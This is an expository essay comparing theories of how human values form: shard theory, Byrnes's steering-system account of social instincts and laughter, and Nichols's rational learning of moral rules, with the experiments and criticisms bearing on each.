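A child who values juice and friends may learn years later in a biology class that her brain has reward circuits and that an electrode could set them off directly, which AI researchers call wireheading. But her existing shards, the learned influences on her decisions, determine which plans attract her. When she imagines life with the electrode, she finds no juice or friends in it, so the plan doesn't attract her, even though it would produce more reward than anything else she could do.

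Udell makes the same argument about heroin. Most people know that it strongly activates the reward circuits, and most never take it. He thinks they foresee that heroin would create a powerful new shard at the expense of everything they now care about, and that their behaviour would be inexplicable if they were seeking reward. The last claim seems too strong. Someone who cared only about total lifetime reward might also refuse heroin, since addiction often leads to years of misery. A better test would be to offer people a safe, permanent electrode whose effect never wore off. If most people who believed it was safe still turned it down, that would be good evidence for the shard account.

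The argument also leaves open what the baby comes to want. When the reward signal arrived, she was aware of both a pouch and a sweet taste, and the signal should strengthen an interest in either. Shard theorists expect most shards to be concerned more with things in the world than with sensations, but the learning rule doesn't obviously guarantee this. With soft drinks, people may mostly want the sensation, since many are content with artificial sweeteners. But few people would accept a hired actor in place of a friend, however often the actor smiled. The theory can't yet explain this difference, though it should be able to.

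A contributor to a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, objects that some people sometimes seem to pursue reward itself when they look for fun or excitement. A shard theorist could reply that a thrill-seeker wants to jump out of an aeroplane and would be disappointed to get the thrill from an injection instead. But the contributor adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to form an accurate concept of reward, and that once they have it, a shard can form around it. The baby's ignorance of reward is therefore part of what protects her from wireheading, while an adult who has read some neuroscience has only her existing values to protect her.

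### The genome and the concept of death

Turner has a more general argument that the inborn equipment must be crude. It concerns the earlier difficulty about fear of death and has four premises.

1. To build in a fear of death directly, the genome would have to specify a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and not when they aren't.
2. People learn the concept of death, so it isn't in the brain at birth.
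3. Different brains store a learned concept in different places and in different ways, so the genome can't specify the circuit by giving it a location.
4. The genome has no other workable way to pick out the concept.

If all four hold, any fear of death must arise indirectly. Turner draws the same conclusion about circuits that would detect whether someone is thinking about their family, dealing with a person of higher status, or being scammed. The last resembles the cheater detector that Cosmides and Tooby proposed, so the argument, if sound, also counts against their proposal. It still allows for circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerves from the eyes and tongue arrive at predictable places. For instance, the genome could attach a detector for cute faces to signals from the retina.

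The first premise only states what "directly" means, so Turner isn't denying that genes affect how much people fear death. The second premise is plausible for death, but a nativist such as Mikhail would reject the equivalent premise for concepts like harm and intention, which he thinks children don't have to learn from scratch.

Turner supports the third premise with the case of people blind from birth. Their brains use the usual visual areas for other things, so their concept of a person is probably in a different place relative to its neighbours. If a circuit made people care about others by checking the usual place for that concept, it should fail in people born blind. But they care about others as much as anyone does. Turner infers that either there is no such circuit or it isn't what makes people care.

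The fourth premise is the weakest. Turner supports it by analogy with engineers, who find it hard to scan a trained artificial network and locate its concept of a tree. Evolution had far more attempts than any engineer, but it worked without foresight. Turner allowed that it might still have found a way. He first put the chance at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher, and lowered it to 3% later in 2022.

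One critic suggested that the genome could encode a few rough examples of a concept and, once the brain had matured, attach fear to whichever neurons responded to all of them. For death, the examples might be whatever follows serious illness and pain, whatever resembles dreamless sleep, and whatever makes other creatures stop being dangerous. Turner thought that such ideas sound plausible but mostly fail when someone tries them. Pope added that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the aversion were built in, he would expect it to appear as soon as they grasped the concept.

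Turner's later research makes the critic's suggestion seem more plausible. Pope told Filan about work in which Turner's team gave a language model the words "good" and "bad" and subtracted its internal activity for "bad" from its activity for "good". When they added the difference back while the model was writing a plan, the plan was nicer. So two examples were enough to locate something like a learned concept. This doesn't refute the fourth premise, because the genome can't feed words into a brain, but it does weaken the analogy with helpless engineers.

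### Innate detectors and bodily signals

Another objection is that the genome already specified circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger before the cortex evolved. The cortex then learned partly by predicting signals from the body, and its concepts became tied to the older circuits as they formed. Imagining an armed stranger in an alley makes a person's heart speed up, wherever their brain stores the concept of an armed stranger. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this. But he knew of no evidence that this mechanism gives the genome access to abstract concepts, and he didn't see how it would help to explain love of one's family.

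Pope went further than Turner in the interview. He described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats disliked it and learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a substance that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it. Simple reinforcement can't account for this, because all the rats' experience with the sprayer had been unpleasant.

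Pope's explanation, like Byrnes's, is that the genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt. As a rat explores its cage, this predictor comes to respond to the sprayer, although the genome contains nothing about sprayers. When the rat runs short of salt, another inborn circuit makes it want whatever the predictor is responding to. Pope calls the predictor a "learned pointer" because it lets a fixed circuit refer to something the rat has learned.

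Filan asked how anything similar could work for religiosity, which seems very different from salt. Pope suggested that inborn circuits might detect awe and reward it more strongly in some people than in others. Filan objected that if people learn emotions such as awe and anger, different brains will presumably store them in different places. Pope replied that a circuit could detect correlates of an emotion instead. For example, suppose anger tends to occur with both hunger and pain. Fewer other states occur with both than with just one, so a circuit that responded to states associated with both would pick out anger more often than not.

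If this is right, the genome can point to learned concepts after all, although only roughly and through things that inborn circuits can already sense. This is more believable than Turner's original conclusion, but less distinctive. A nativist could accept it and propose a few dozen more pointers, and at some point the inborn equipment would no longer be crude. Shard theorists have not supplied a list of pointers or reward circuits, so it is hard to say how far their view is from that point.

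### Near and distant strangers

Most people would ruin an expensive suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Far fewer would give the price of the suit to save a child in another country, although distance seems morally irrelevant, as the philosopher Peter Singer argued. Pope and Turner think their theory explains the difference.

A small boy sees another child crying and hands over a toy, and the other child smiles. If smiles set off a reward circuit, the signal strengthens what was in the boy's mind, including the sight of an unhappy face and the idea of doing something about it. This happens many times as he grows up, nearly always with people he can see. The resulting shard responds strongly to someone in distress in front of him. A paragraph about famine has little in common with those occasions, so it triggers the shard weakly or not at all. He can still work out that a starving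 child far away matters just as much, but that conclusion doesn't make him want to help as much as seeing her would.

This is a good explanation, but other accounts of value formation explain the same fact. Early humans could rarely help anyone out of sight, so there was no selection pressure for much concern about distant strangers. Culture could also explain it, since most cultures condemn a person who walks past a drowning child but treat foreign charity as optional. Pope told Filan that shard theory's explanation here is mostly "a retrodiction instead of a prediction", since he and Turner knew how people behave before they explained it.

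Pope and Turner think their theory rules some things out. It couldn't explain people becoming anxious around tall sunflowers, because no inborn circuit responds to sunflowers and nothing bad usually happens near them. Turner makes a similar point about experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat. The theory would have trouble explaining the result if they had become equally obedient around a chihuahua. It passes both tests, but it is hard to think of a theory that would fail them. Shard theorists also risk explaining any odd preference by supposing a suitable reward in childhood, since there is rarely a record to check.

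A more demanding test would need children with an unusual history of rewards. For example, a girl's family might sponsor children abroad. Every month a letter arrives with a photograph of a smiling face, and everyone praises her for helping. Shard theory predicts that as an adult she will respond to appeals on behalf of distant strangers much more than other people do, but won't be much more willing than they are to help a neighbour move a sofa. If people evolved a built-in preference for those nearby, the letters should make less difference. Researchers would have to assign the letters to families at random, because children of generous parents inherit their parents' genes as well as learning their habits.

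### Embarrassment, hindsight and principle

In the pond example, someone who walked past the child would be ashamed if anyone saw, and the prospect of shame may do as much as sympathy to get them into the water. In shard theory, embarrassment has to act as a negative reward that weakens whatever led to it. But people feel embarrassed because of what they believe others think of them, and Turner argued that the genome can't detect learned, abstract things of this sort. Pope and Turner concede that they don't know how embarrassment triggers the negative reward. This is a large gap, since much of moral life depends on what other people think, and Byrnes tries to fill it with a much more elaborate inborn reward system.

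Udell raises another problem, which is that people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. A man of forty may realise that he treated a flatmate badly at twenty and behave differently from then on, although nothing has punished him for it since. A crude credit rule that looks back thirty seconds can't do this, and has no access to his improved understanding. Udell speculates that shards might learn to influence what the brain rehearses, and so strengthen or weaken one another, but he admits that shard theory has no good account of the change.

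*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, a review of the theory against psychology and neuroscience, makes a related criticism. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, the learning of associations between events, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may allow people to learn values in a less piecemeal way. In the interview, Filan gave the example that he is a vegan and rejects meat on a menu on principle, although he doesn't find it unappetising. Pope replied that Filan is unusual in this, and that people may learn a preference for consistency in their beliefs which sometimes spreads to what they eat. That may be true, but many people keep religious dietary laws in every restaurant they visit, so principles that govern what people eat can't be that rare.

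These problems would be easier to assess if the theory were more precise. It has not been stated mathematically. Nobody has given an exact definition of a shard or a procedure for finding shards in a person or a machine. The theory also doesn't specify how strong a shard becomes after a given history of rewards.

### Later work and criticism

Turner later said that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because critics kept telling him that everybody already knew it. He had also come to think that experiments were more useful than further theory. In one experiment, his group studied an artificial agent that had learned to run through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still tended to head for the top right. Turner's group found two influences on its behaviour. One drew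 it towards the top right, and the other drew it towards the cheese when the cheese was close by. So reinforcement can produce something like shards in a small network. A child's brain might work the same way, but the experiment can't show that it does.

It is also unclear how long shards would last in a person who reflects on them. A woman who cares a lot about her health may avoid bakeries, so her liking for pastries is seldom triggered, is no longer rewarded and fades. If this went on for long enough, a few shards that favor long-term goals might control everything she does. The contributor to the later discussion who raised the point about excitement expects intelligence and reflection to have this effect, and concludes that shard theory describes animals better than adult humans. Another participant couldn't tell whether the theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage.

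Pope used to think that shards would strike every bargain that benefited them all, until the person acted on a single consistent set of preferences. He now thinks that a brain could not finish this process, because it would have to predict every situation the person will ever face and weigh the shards for each one, which takes far more computation than a brain can manage.

Some critics accept most of the theory but complain that little of it is new. One called "shard theory" mostly an attractive name for Byrnes's account of drives in the brain. Pope agrees that the two are closely related, but Byrnes places much more of the complexity in the reward system.

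## The view that a complicated inborn reward system trains a simple learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, agrees with shard theorists that people learn their concepts from experience and their wants from reward. But he expects the inborn reward system to contain dozens of drives, including some that depend on what other people seem to feel. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), he traces every human desire, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to this system.

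### One system learns and the other steers

In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of its wiring. It runs many reflexes by itself and sends the signals, including reward, that train the learning system.

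Byrnes compares the steering system to tax software, which needs rules for details such as which extra forms a company in California must attach. Nobody could deduce these rules from a general principle, so a programmer has to write each one. Similarly, the genome has to specify that an undernourished animal should feel hungry, find food more rewarding, grow more slowly and become less sensitive to pain.

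The learner is simple only compared with the reward system, since it has an inborn layout and several learning rules. But Byrnes thinks that a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex learn in roughly the same way. The squirrel buries nuts mainly because its steering system rewards different things than a person's does, just as one program can learn either chess or Go, depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning. The innate specification therefore has a much longer description than the learning rule.

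Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, and he defends Byrnes's version of the idea in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He argues that evolution had to reward intermediate things such as warmth, play, exploration and company, because a reward for reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything. This is a good argument for several innate drives, but it doesn't establish whether people need ten or a thousand.

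Each system also needs its own senses. A dark blob that expands overhead is often a bird of prey, so a mouse should run from it. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such blobs, but Byrnes accepts Turner's premise that learned concepts end up in unpredictable places. The mouse therefore needs a second, cruder visual system with fixed wiring in the brainstem, which people also have. But Byrnes doesn't conclude that the genome has no way to reach learned concepts.

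### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned idea

Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would feel ashamed, and much of the shame would come from his steering system, even though that system has no concept of a scientist, admiration or a mistake. The brain learns a vast number of concepts, and some of them have to trigger the right inborn reactions even though none has a label that a fixed circuit could read. Byrnes calls this the symbol-grounding problem.

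In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes rejects two quick answers. The first is that the genome wires the right neurons to the shame circuit, which it can't do for the reason just given. The second is that the brain learns the connection, which is incomplete because learning needs some signal that indicates when the brain got it right. Byrnes concedes that one could instead conclude, as a nativist might, that people don't learn all their concepts from scratch. He thinks there is a better solution, and fear of spiders is the easiest example of it.

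A detector in the brainstem responds to small things that skitter, which include centipedes as well as spiders. When it responds, the heart speeds up and the eyes and attention turn towards the movement. A group of neurons that Byrnes calls a thought assessor receives input from the cortex and learns to predict this reaction. It strengthens its connections from whatever concepts were active when the reaction occurred, and weakens them when it predicts a reaction that doesn't come. Its output also goes back to the steering system, where it can set off the reaction by itself. If someone tells you that there is a spider on your back, your heart speeds up even though the detector hasn't responded.

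Made-up numbers can show how the assessor learns to react to spiders. Suppose it adds up a weight for each active concept, all the weights start at 0, the reaction counts as 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. You see a spider on an exercise bike in a basement. The prediction was 0, so the error is 1, and the weights for "spider", "bike" and "basement" each rise to 0.1. The next day you see a bike at the gym and nothing happens. The error is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the weight for "bike" falls to 0.09. Then you see a spider in the garden. The assessor predicts 0.1, the error is 0.9, and the weight for "spider" rises to 0.19. After enough spiders and enough harmless bikes, the assessor predicts fright for spiders but not for bikes.

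A reader objected that people don't seem to become afraid of exercise bikes in this way. Byrnes replied that they probably do become wary, but too slightly to notice, and that the effect wears off.

The assessor's feedback keeps a man who has seen a spider near his bed uncomfortable until he removes it, because the assessor responds to his belief that the spider is there. If only the detector could make the spider unpleasant, he could solve the problem by shutting his eyes. The assessor's feedback also allows people to get rewards just by thinking. For example, someone may realise an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment, and feel pleased then.

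Marblestone says there may be hundreds or thousands of thought assessors, each predicting a different signal, such as goosebumps or crying. The salt predictor in Pope's explanation of the rats is another example.

### Imprinting

Imprinting is a simple case of the same arrangement. Bostrom used it as an example of how experience can supply the object of a value. A baby goose follows whatever suitable object it saw between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box.

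Byrnes suggests that the gosling has a thought assessor for "mother" and a crude detector that responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those three hours, the detector's response trains the assessor to respond to what the gosling is looking at. Then the assessor permanently stops learning. After that, it responds to one particular goose or boot, and the steering system rewards the gosling for staying close to whatever triggers the assessor.

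The genome only has to supply a rough description, a time window and a reward. Byrnes says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it works this way. If it does, the detector should still respond to other mother-like objects after the sixteenth hour, even though the gosling no longer learns to follow them.

He sketches a related mechanism for small children's fear of strangers. A detector for adult humans triggers fear by default, unless the child's thought assessors predict comfort. When a stranger stays for an hour and turns out to be fun, the assessors change their prediction, and the child is no longer afraid of that person on the next visit.

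### Laughter

Byrnes's *A Theory of Laughter* (2023) traces a reaction from infancy to adult tastes. It adopts an old idea that humour grew out of play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* discusses a version in which humour evolved from mock aggression in apes. Young animals play-fight to practise for real fights, and they need a signal that stops a play fight from becoming a real one. Dogs signal by bowing, rats by chirping at a pitch too high for people to hear, and people by laughing.

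Byrnes proposes that people laugh when the steering system gets some evidence that the stakes are high and, at the same time, stronger evidence that they are low. When a father tickles his daughter, the unexpected touch on her ribs suggests high stakes, and his familiar presence is stronger evidence of low stakes. She can't tickle herself, because she expects her own touch and it doesn't startle her. If an attacker grabbed her in the same places, she would scream, because she would have no such evidence that the stakes were low.

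As she gets older, she learns to find more abstract things alarming, such as embarrassment, confusion and broken taboos. Byrnes illustrates this with a joke. A hunter phones emergency services because his friend has collapsed and seems dead. The operator tells him to make sure his friend is dead first, and then hears a shot. Byrnes thinks listeners switch rapidly between seeing the scene as an emergency and as a hunt, where it is normal to make sure an animal is dead. Bodily reactions fade more slowly than thoughts, so the alarm from one reading overlaps with the calm from the other.

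Some evidence supports an inborn mechanism. Rats whose cortex has been surgically removed play much as other rats do, so play can't depend on what the cortex has learned. However, Byrnes found no measurements of whether those rats also chirp.

Tickling may be a problem for the theory. People laugh even when they find tickling unpleasant, according to a lecture from Gresham College in London. Byrnes thinks that tickling becomes unpleasant when it is strong enough to cut off the evidence of safety, but then the laughter should stop too. He could reply that these people still feel safe enough to laugh, but that would mean little without a way to measure the feeling of safety that doesn't rely on the laughter. Puns are another difficulty. Many aren't alarming on either reading, so Byrnes has to count a moment of confusion as mild alarm.

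### How another person's feelings become a reward

People can't sense others' opinions directly, as they can a spider or a tickling hand. Byrnes therefore needs a further mechanism, which he sets out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, last revised in May).

Suppose a colleague you admire finds a mistake in your report, looks up and frowns. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and perhaps eye contact respond to her and trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. This draws your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of your own body. Your concepts of feelings normally have to fit those sensations, but in that moment they can respond to your thoughts about her instead. You have learned from frowning yourself that it goes with displeasure, so her frown activates your concept of displeasure.

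One of your thought assessors has learned to respond to that concept from the times you were displeased yourself, so it now sends a signal for displeasure to the steering system. A gate that opens only during the social attention reflex lets this signal through to a circuit for other people's feelings, which is how the steering system distinguishes her displeasure from yours. The assessor must not learn at such moments, because her displeasure often comes without any of yours, and learning from those cases would gradually stop it from responding to hers.

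Two more signals determine what happens next. One tracks whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and the other is a brief burst of arousal that tracks how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives no equation, but his description amounts to something like

reward = F × A × P

where F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, A is arousal from 0 to 1, and P is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. If your colleague has F = 0.8 and A = 0.9, and her frown counts as P = −0.5, the reward is −0.36. The same frown from a stranger across the street, with F = 0.1 and A = 0.2, gives −0.01. From a rival with F = −0.8 and A = 0.9 it gives +0.36, and you enjoy it.

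This would explain how embarrassment can become a negative reward, which Pope and Turner could not explain. The steering system doesn't need a concept of a colleague or a mistake, because the learning system interprets the situation and passes on only a feeling. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* therefore concludes that inborn social reactions can respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. For example, if you imagine that someone is looking at a saxophone, your steering system cannot use that information.

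One reader doubted that the concept of happiness in "she's happy" has enough in common with feeling happy for this to work, and thought it more likely that people evolved direct responses to facial expressions. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is a good reason to doubt that facial expressions are essential, but people could still have evolved direct responses to other cues, such as tone of voice, which blind people can hear.

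### Sympathy reward

Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you (*Social drives 1*, 2025).

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to feel good about you |
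| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward is the simpler of the two rewards that matter most here. It makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, whether you see it or only believe it is happening. After many such rewards, people come to want their friends to do well for its own sake. Byrnes thinks sympathy reward also helps to produce general moral principles. For example, the principle that no one should suffer appeals to people largely because of sympathy reward.

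On this account, the drive can fail when any of the signals behind it is missing, so dehumanization needs no special mechanism. You may not think about the person at all. You may notice only their deformity, or see them as a kind of machine, so that the social attention reflex never occurs. You may see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that they are fine.

Sympathy can encourage these failures. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant, you can get relief by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that he brought it on himself. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people don't always look away. He suggests that anxiety keeps their attention on the sufferer, and that they like to think of themselves as compassionate because others would admire it. So sympathy reward needs help from other drives to produce reliable compassion.

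Sympathy can make people too eager to produce good feelings. Someone moved only by sympathy would be inclined to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. This would horrify most people, and Byrnes attributes much of their restraint to approval reward.

### Approval reward

The circuit responds especially strongly when someone looks you in the eye or speaks to you, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about you. Over the years, you therefore learn to want your friends to be happy *with you*, as well as happy in general. Byrnes considers this the most elegant part of his theory, because the circuit for compassion also produces a drive to be liked, without needing a separate mechanism.

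Byrnes uses approval reward to explain many values. People want credit for helping and hate blame, which often makes them helpful. They also seek prestige and follow norms, especially those of people they look up to, so a thirteen-year-old copies seventeen-year-olds and ignores forty-year-olds. Pride comes from imagining approval. A boy whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride each time he imagines them seeing him in a pair, and Byrnes guesses that people may do something like this ten thousand times a day.

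This would also shape what people want to want. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, he will probably see walking as part of who he is and reading as a bad habit. Filan refuses meat on principle, which shard theory handled awkwardly. His refusal might have a similar origin, even when he eats alone.

Approval is an unreliable source of good values because friends can admire anything. The same drive for approval makes one person honest and another ruthless. It also encourages people to hide their mistakes and play down bad news, and tempts the powerful to surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes expects people to feel some reluctance to break a norm even when no one could find out, much as someone might feel nervous sitting on a sealed box with a huge spider in it. But if thought assessors unlearn predictions that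 fail, that reluctance should fade in someone who keeps breaking the norm and never gets caught.

Byrnes thinks that kindness and the desire to be liked vary fairly independently, even though in his account one circuit produces both sympathy and approval reward. His explanation is that different things set off the circuit in different people. A woman who hardly reacts to people in the background, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will mostly get rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will care more about being liked than about others' welfare. He guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, are like this, but he hasn't checked.

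Byrnes gives several reasons to think the wish for admiration is innate. Children crave it early, even when it gets them nothing, and he believes that people in all cultures want it. He would also be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. None of this is very strong evidence. Parents everywhere give approval together with food and comfort, so children could learn to like approval by association. The Tom Hanks example also doesn't fit well with Byrnes's later view that approval matters in proportion to the stakes, unless fame raises arousal in some other way.

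### Objections

The main problem with this view is that nobody has found the circuits it requires. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* places the social attention reflex probably somewhere in the hypothalamus, and the friend-or-enemy signal probably in its middle part. It lists five candidate regions for the assessors that recognise feelings, but doesn't choose among them. Researchers have found hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and mating in mice, so social drives can be located there, but Byrnes's theory needs different circuits. He is very confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls the specific social drives he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". Marblestone also says the theory's details are far from validated.

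Approval reward may not explain why people punish those who break norms. A reader pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if others already see the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for it, so the practice would never start. Sympathy for victims could lead people to start punishing harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

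Byrnes replied with a two-stage explanation. In the first stage, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone has seen this sort of thing, and learns from it that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. In the second stage, Carol wants to impress Doris, who loves honesty. Carol gets angry at a liar, knowing that Doris will infer that Carol loves honesty too. The explanation is plausible, but the first stage relies on a mechanism for coming to see someone as an enemy, which Byrnes says he hasn't worked out. So approval reward helps to explain why punishment spreads, but not why it began.

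The scheme may also be flexible enough to fit almost any finding. Byrnes accepts that many unknown circuits affect who counts as a friend and many things affect arousal. If both signals can vary freely, the equation above can produce any reaction to anyone. He anticipates a similar complaint about his theory of laughter, that he can always say "high-stakes" is only a rough name for the real signal, and he calls the complaint fair.

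Still, Byrnes has had to change the theory at least once because it didn't fit the facts. He originally thought that people laugh only if the steering system also has evidence that they are with others. An autistic reader said that this didn't match their own experience. Byrnes later concluded that such evidence is especially likely to be missing in autistic people, which would have meant that they never laugh, so he dropped the condition.

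### What would refute it

Byrnes holds that a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward, which researchers could test in animals. In one experiment he cites, rats released trapped companions, but only when they felt friendly towards them. Suppose researchers found the steering neurons that make a companion's distress unpleasant or its relief pleasant, and silenced them in rats that had already learned to open the trap. If Byrnes is right, the rats should continue for a while and then lose interest, as they would with a lever that no longer gave food. If they went on releasing companions for months, and the researchers had ruled out other rewards such as company, then the desire to help would not depend on an innate drive in the way Byrnes thinks. But the experiment wouldn't test his account of how people read feelings, because rats may simply like the sound of a contented companion.

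Byrnes's claims about particular circuits are easier to refute by tracing the wiring. Researchers have already found a region of the rat brainstem involved in laughter, and Byrnes proposes tracing which neurons send signals to it. If he is right, this should reveal a small group of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, that combines signals of high stakes with signals of low stakes. If researchers traced all the inputs and found no such group there or elsewhere in the steering system, his account of laughter would be wrong. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which he expects within years, would allow a similar check on the social attention reflex. The detectors for other mice should connect, directly or through a few steps, to cells that shift attention away from the animal's own body. If they don't, mice lack the mechanism, and Byrnes would have to abandon the claim or argue that the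 mechanism evolved later.

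## The view that values are learned from culture by general reasoning

If Byrnes is right, approval reward explains why a boy wants to wear what his friends admire, but not why they admire baggy jeans while boys elsewhere admire piety or skill with a spear. These tastes change too fast for genes to account for them, so children must learn them from the people around them. Several philosophers and psychologists go further and hold that most of the complexity of human values lies in what a culture teaches, and that children acquire this through the same inference, language and learning from reward that they use for everything else.

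### Inferring how far a rule extends

Mikhail bases his case for an inborn moral grammar on distinctions that children make without being taught them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), accepts that children make these distinctions but thinks they can work them out from examples.

Most people think a rule against littering forbids dropping a wrapper but doesn't require picking up someone else's. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing. According to the philosopher Joshua May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), Nichols thinks parents tell children most rules, since it would be cruel to make children discover them by painful trial and error. But parents rarely explain how far a rule extends.

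Nichols's answer is the size principle. When several rules fit all the examples and one lies inside another, the examples favour the rule that covers fewer cases. May illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have done this, but it would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided die, which is about 460 times less likely than the six-sided die to be the one she rolled.

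Made-up numbers show how this works for litter. Suppose a wide rule covers ten kinds of case, five in which a child drops something and five in which she leaves something lying. A narrow rule covers only the five kinds of dropping. Her father points out five violations, and all of them involve dropping. If he picks his examples at random from the cases his rule covers, each one had a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the wide one. The odds in favour of the narrow rule are therefore

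(1/5)⁵ ÷ (1/10)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32 to 1

If the child had at first thought the wide rule four times as likely as the narrow one, she should now favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1.

The calculation depends on the father picking his examples at random. He may be more likely to notice a falling wrapper than one already on the ground, in which case the lack of examples with wrappers on the ground is weaker evidence that he doesn't mind them. A child who applied the size principle anyway would be too confident in the narrow rule.

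Nichols explains other features of morality similarly. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule against only those. If a teacher lists only prohibitions, the child can infer that anything not on the list is allowed. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people also use the level of agreement about a moral claim as evidence of whether it holds for everyone or only relative to some standard.

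May points out that many everyday rules are wide. People wrong one another by ignoring emails, leaving dishes unwashed and forgetting birthdays, usually without intending any harm. Nichols can reply that children infer wide rules when they hear examples that only a wide rule covers. This seems right, since children do hear such examples when their parents complain about unwashed dishes.

### Testing the size principle

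Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), took the size principle from research on how people learn words. They found that participants needed only one example of someone deliberately causing an outcome to infer a rule against causing it but not against allowing it. The size principle can't explain this by itself, because one example in the litter case gives odds of only 2 to 1, so the participants must already have expected the narrow rule.

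Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn this expectation because most of the rules they meet forbid acts. They taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome and others three rules against producing one. When both groups then learned a new rule, the first group was more likely to think that it forbade allowing an outcome as well as producing it. In a second study, three rules against allowing an outcome had more effect than one. So experience can shift the expectation, but it may not have created it, since an inborn expectation could also shift after three counterexamples.

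Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly. They showed 480 adults an island with two kinds of cartoon inhabitant, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

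If the rule covered everyone, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four violators to come from a small group, but no great surprise for them to come from a large one. The researchers compared the adults with an ideal learner that starts by giving the two rules equal probability.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Ideal learner's probability that the rule covers everyone | Adults who applied it to the other group |
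|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but much less than they should have. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start by expecting rules to cover everyone, but no single starting expectation fits the results. To reach 28% in the first row, a learner would have to start by thinking the wide rule about 240 times as likely as the narrow one. The ratio would have to be about 10 for the second row and about 2 for the third. Perhaps some participants ignored the group sizes altogether, but either way, people seem to use the statistics only weakly.

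The results for 120 children fit this view less well. Seven- and eight-year-olds inferred a narrow rule in 33% of trials when the violators came from the small group and 18% when they came from the large one. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 8% and 15%, so their judgements didn't follow the size principle, although some of them did better when they put the rule in their own words. Yet three- and four-year-olds can use similar statistics to work out which toys someone prefers. By the age of five, children know many rules that apply only to some people. If they don't reliably use the size principle for rules until later, they must learn these limits in some other way, perhaps from adults telling them.

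Nichols's learner also starts with a good deal of conceptual knowledge. It needs the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause, which could be inborn. Unlike Mikhail's view, though, Nichols's doesn't require any moral concept to be inborn.

### Whether people inherit a system for norms

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit a system for learning and following norms. One part detects signs of a norm, identifies its content and passes this to a second part, which stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates the person to comply and to punish those who don't. Sripada and Stich agreed that children learn most of the content of norms from their culture.

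Researchers who favour an inborn system for norms have pointed out that every society has norms, that norms govern important matters such as food and sex, that children grasp them early, and that people follow them for their own sake. They found it hard to see how else to explain all this. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, replies that none of these facts requires an inborn system. Societies with similar problems could use general intelligence to reach roughly similar solutions. A capacity can be important without being inherited, as reading is. Early development would be good evidence only if children knew more than they could have learned by then, and Heyes thinks they have plenty to learn from. For example, adults unintentionally reveal their attitudes through tone of voice and casual remarks about the neighbours.

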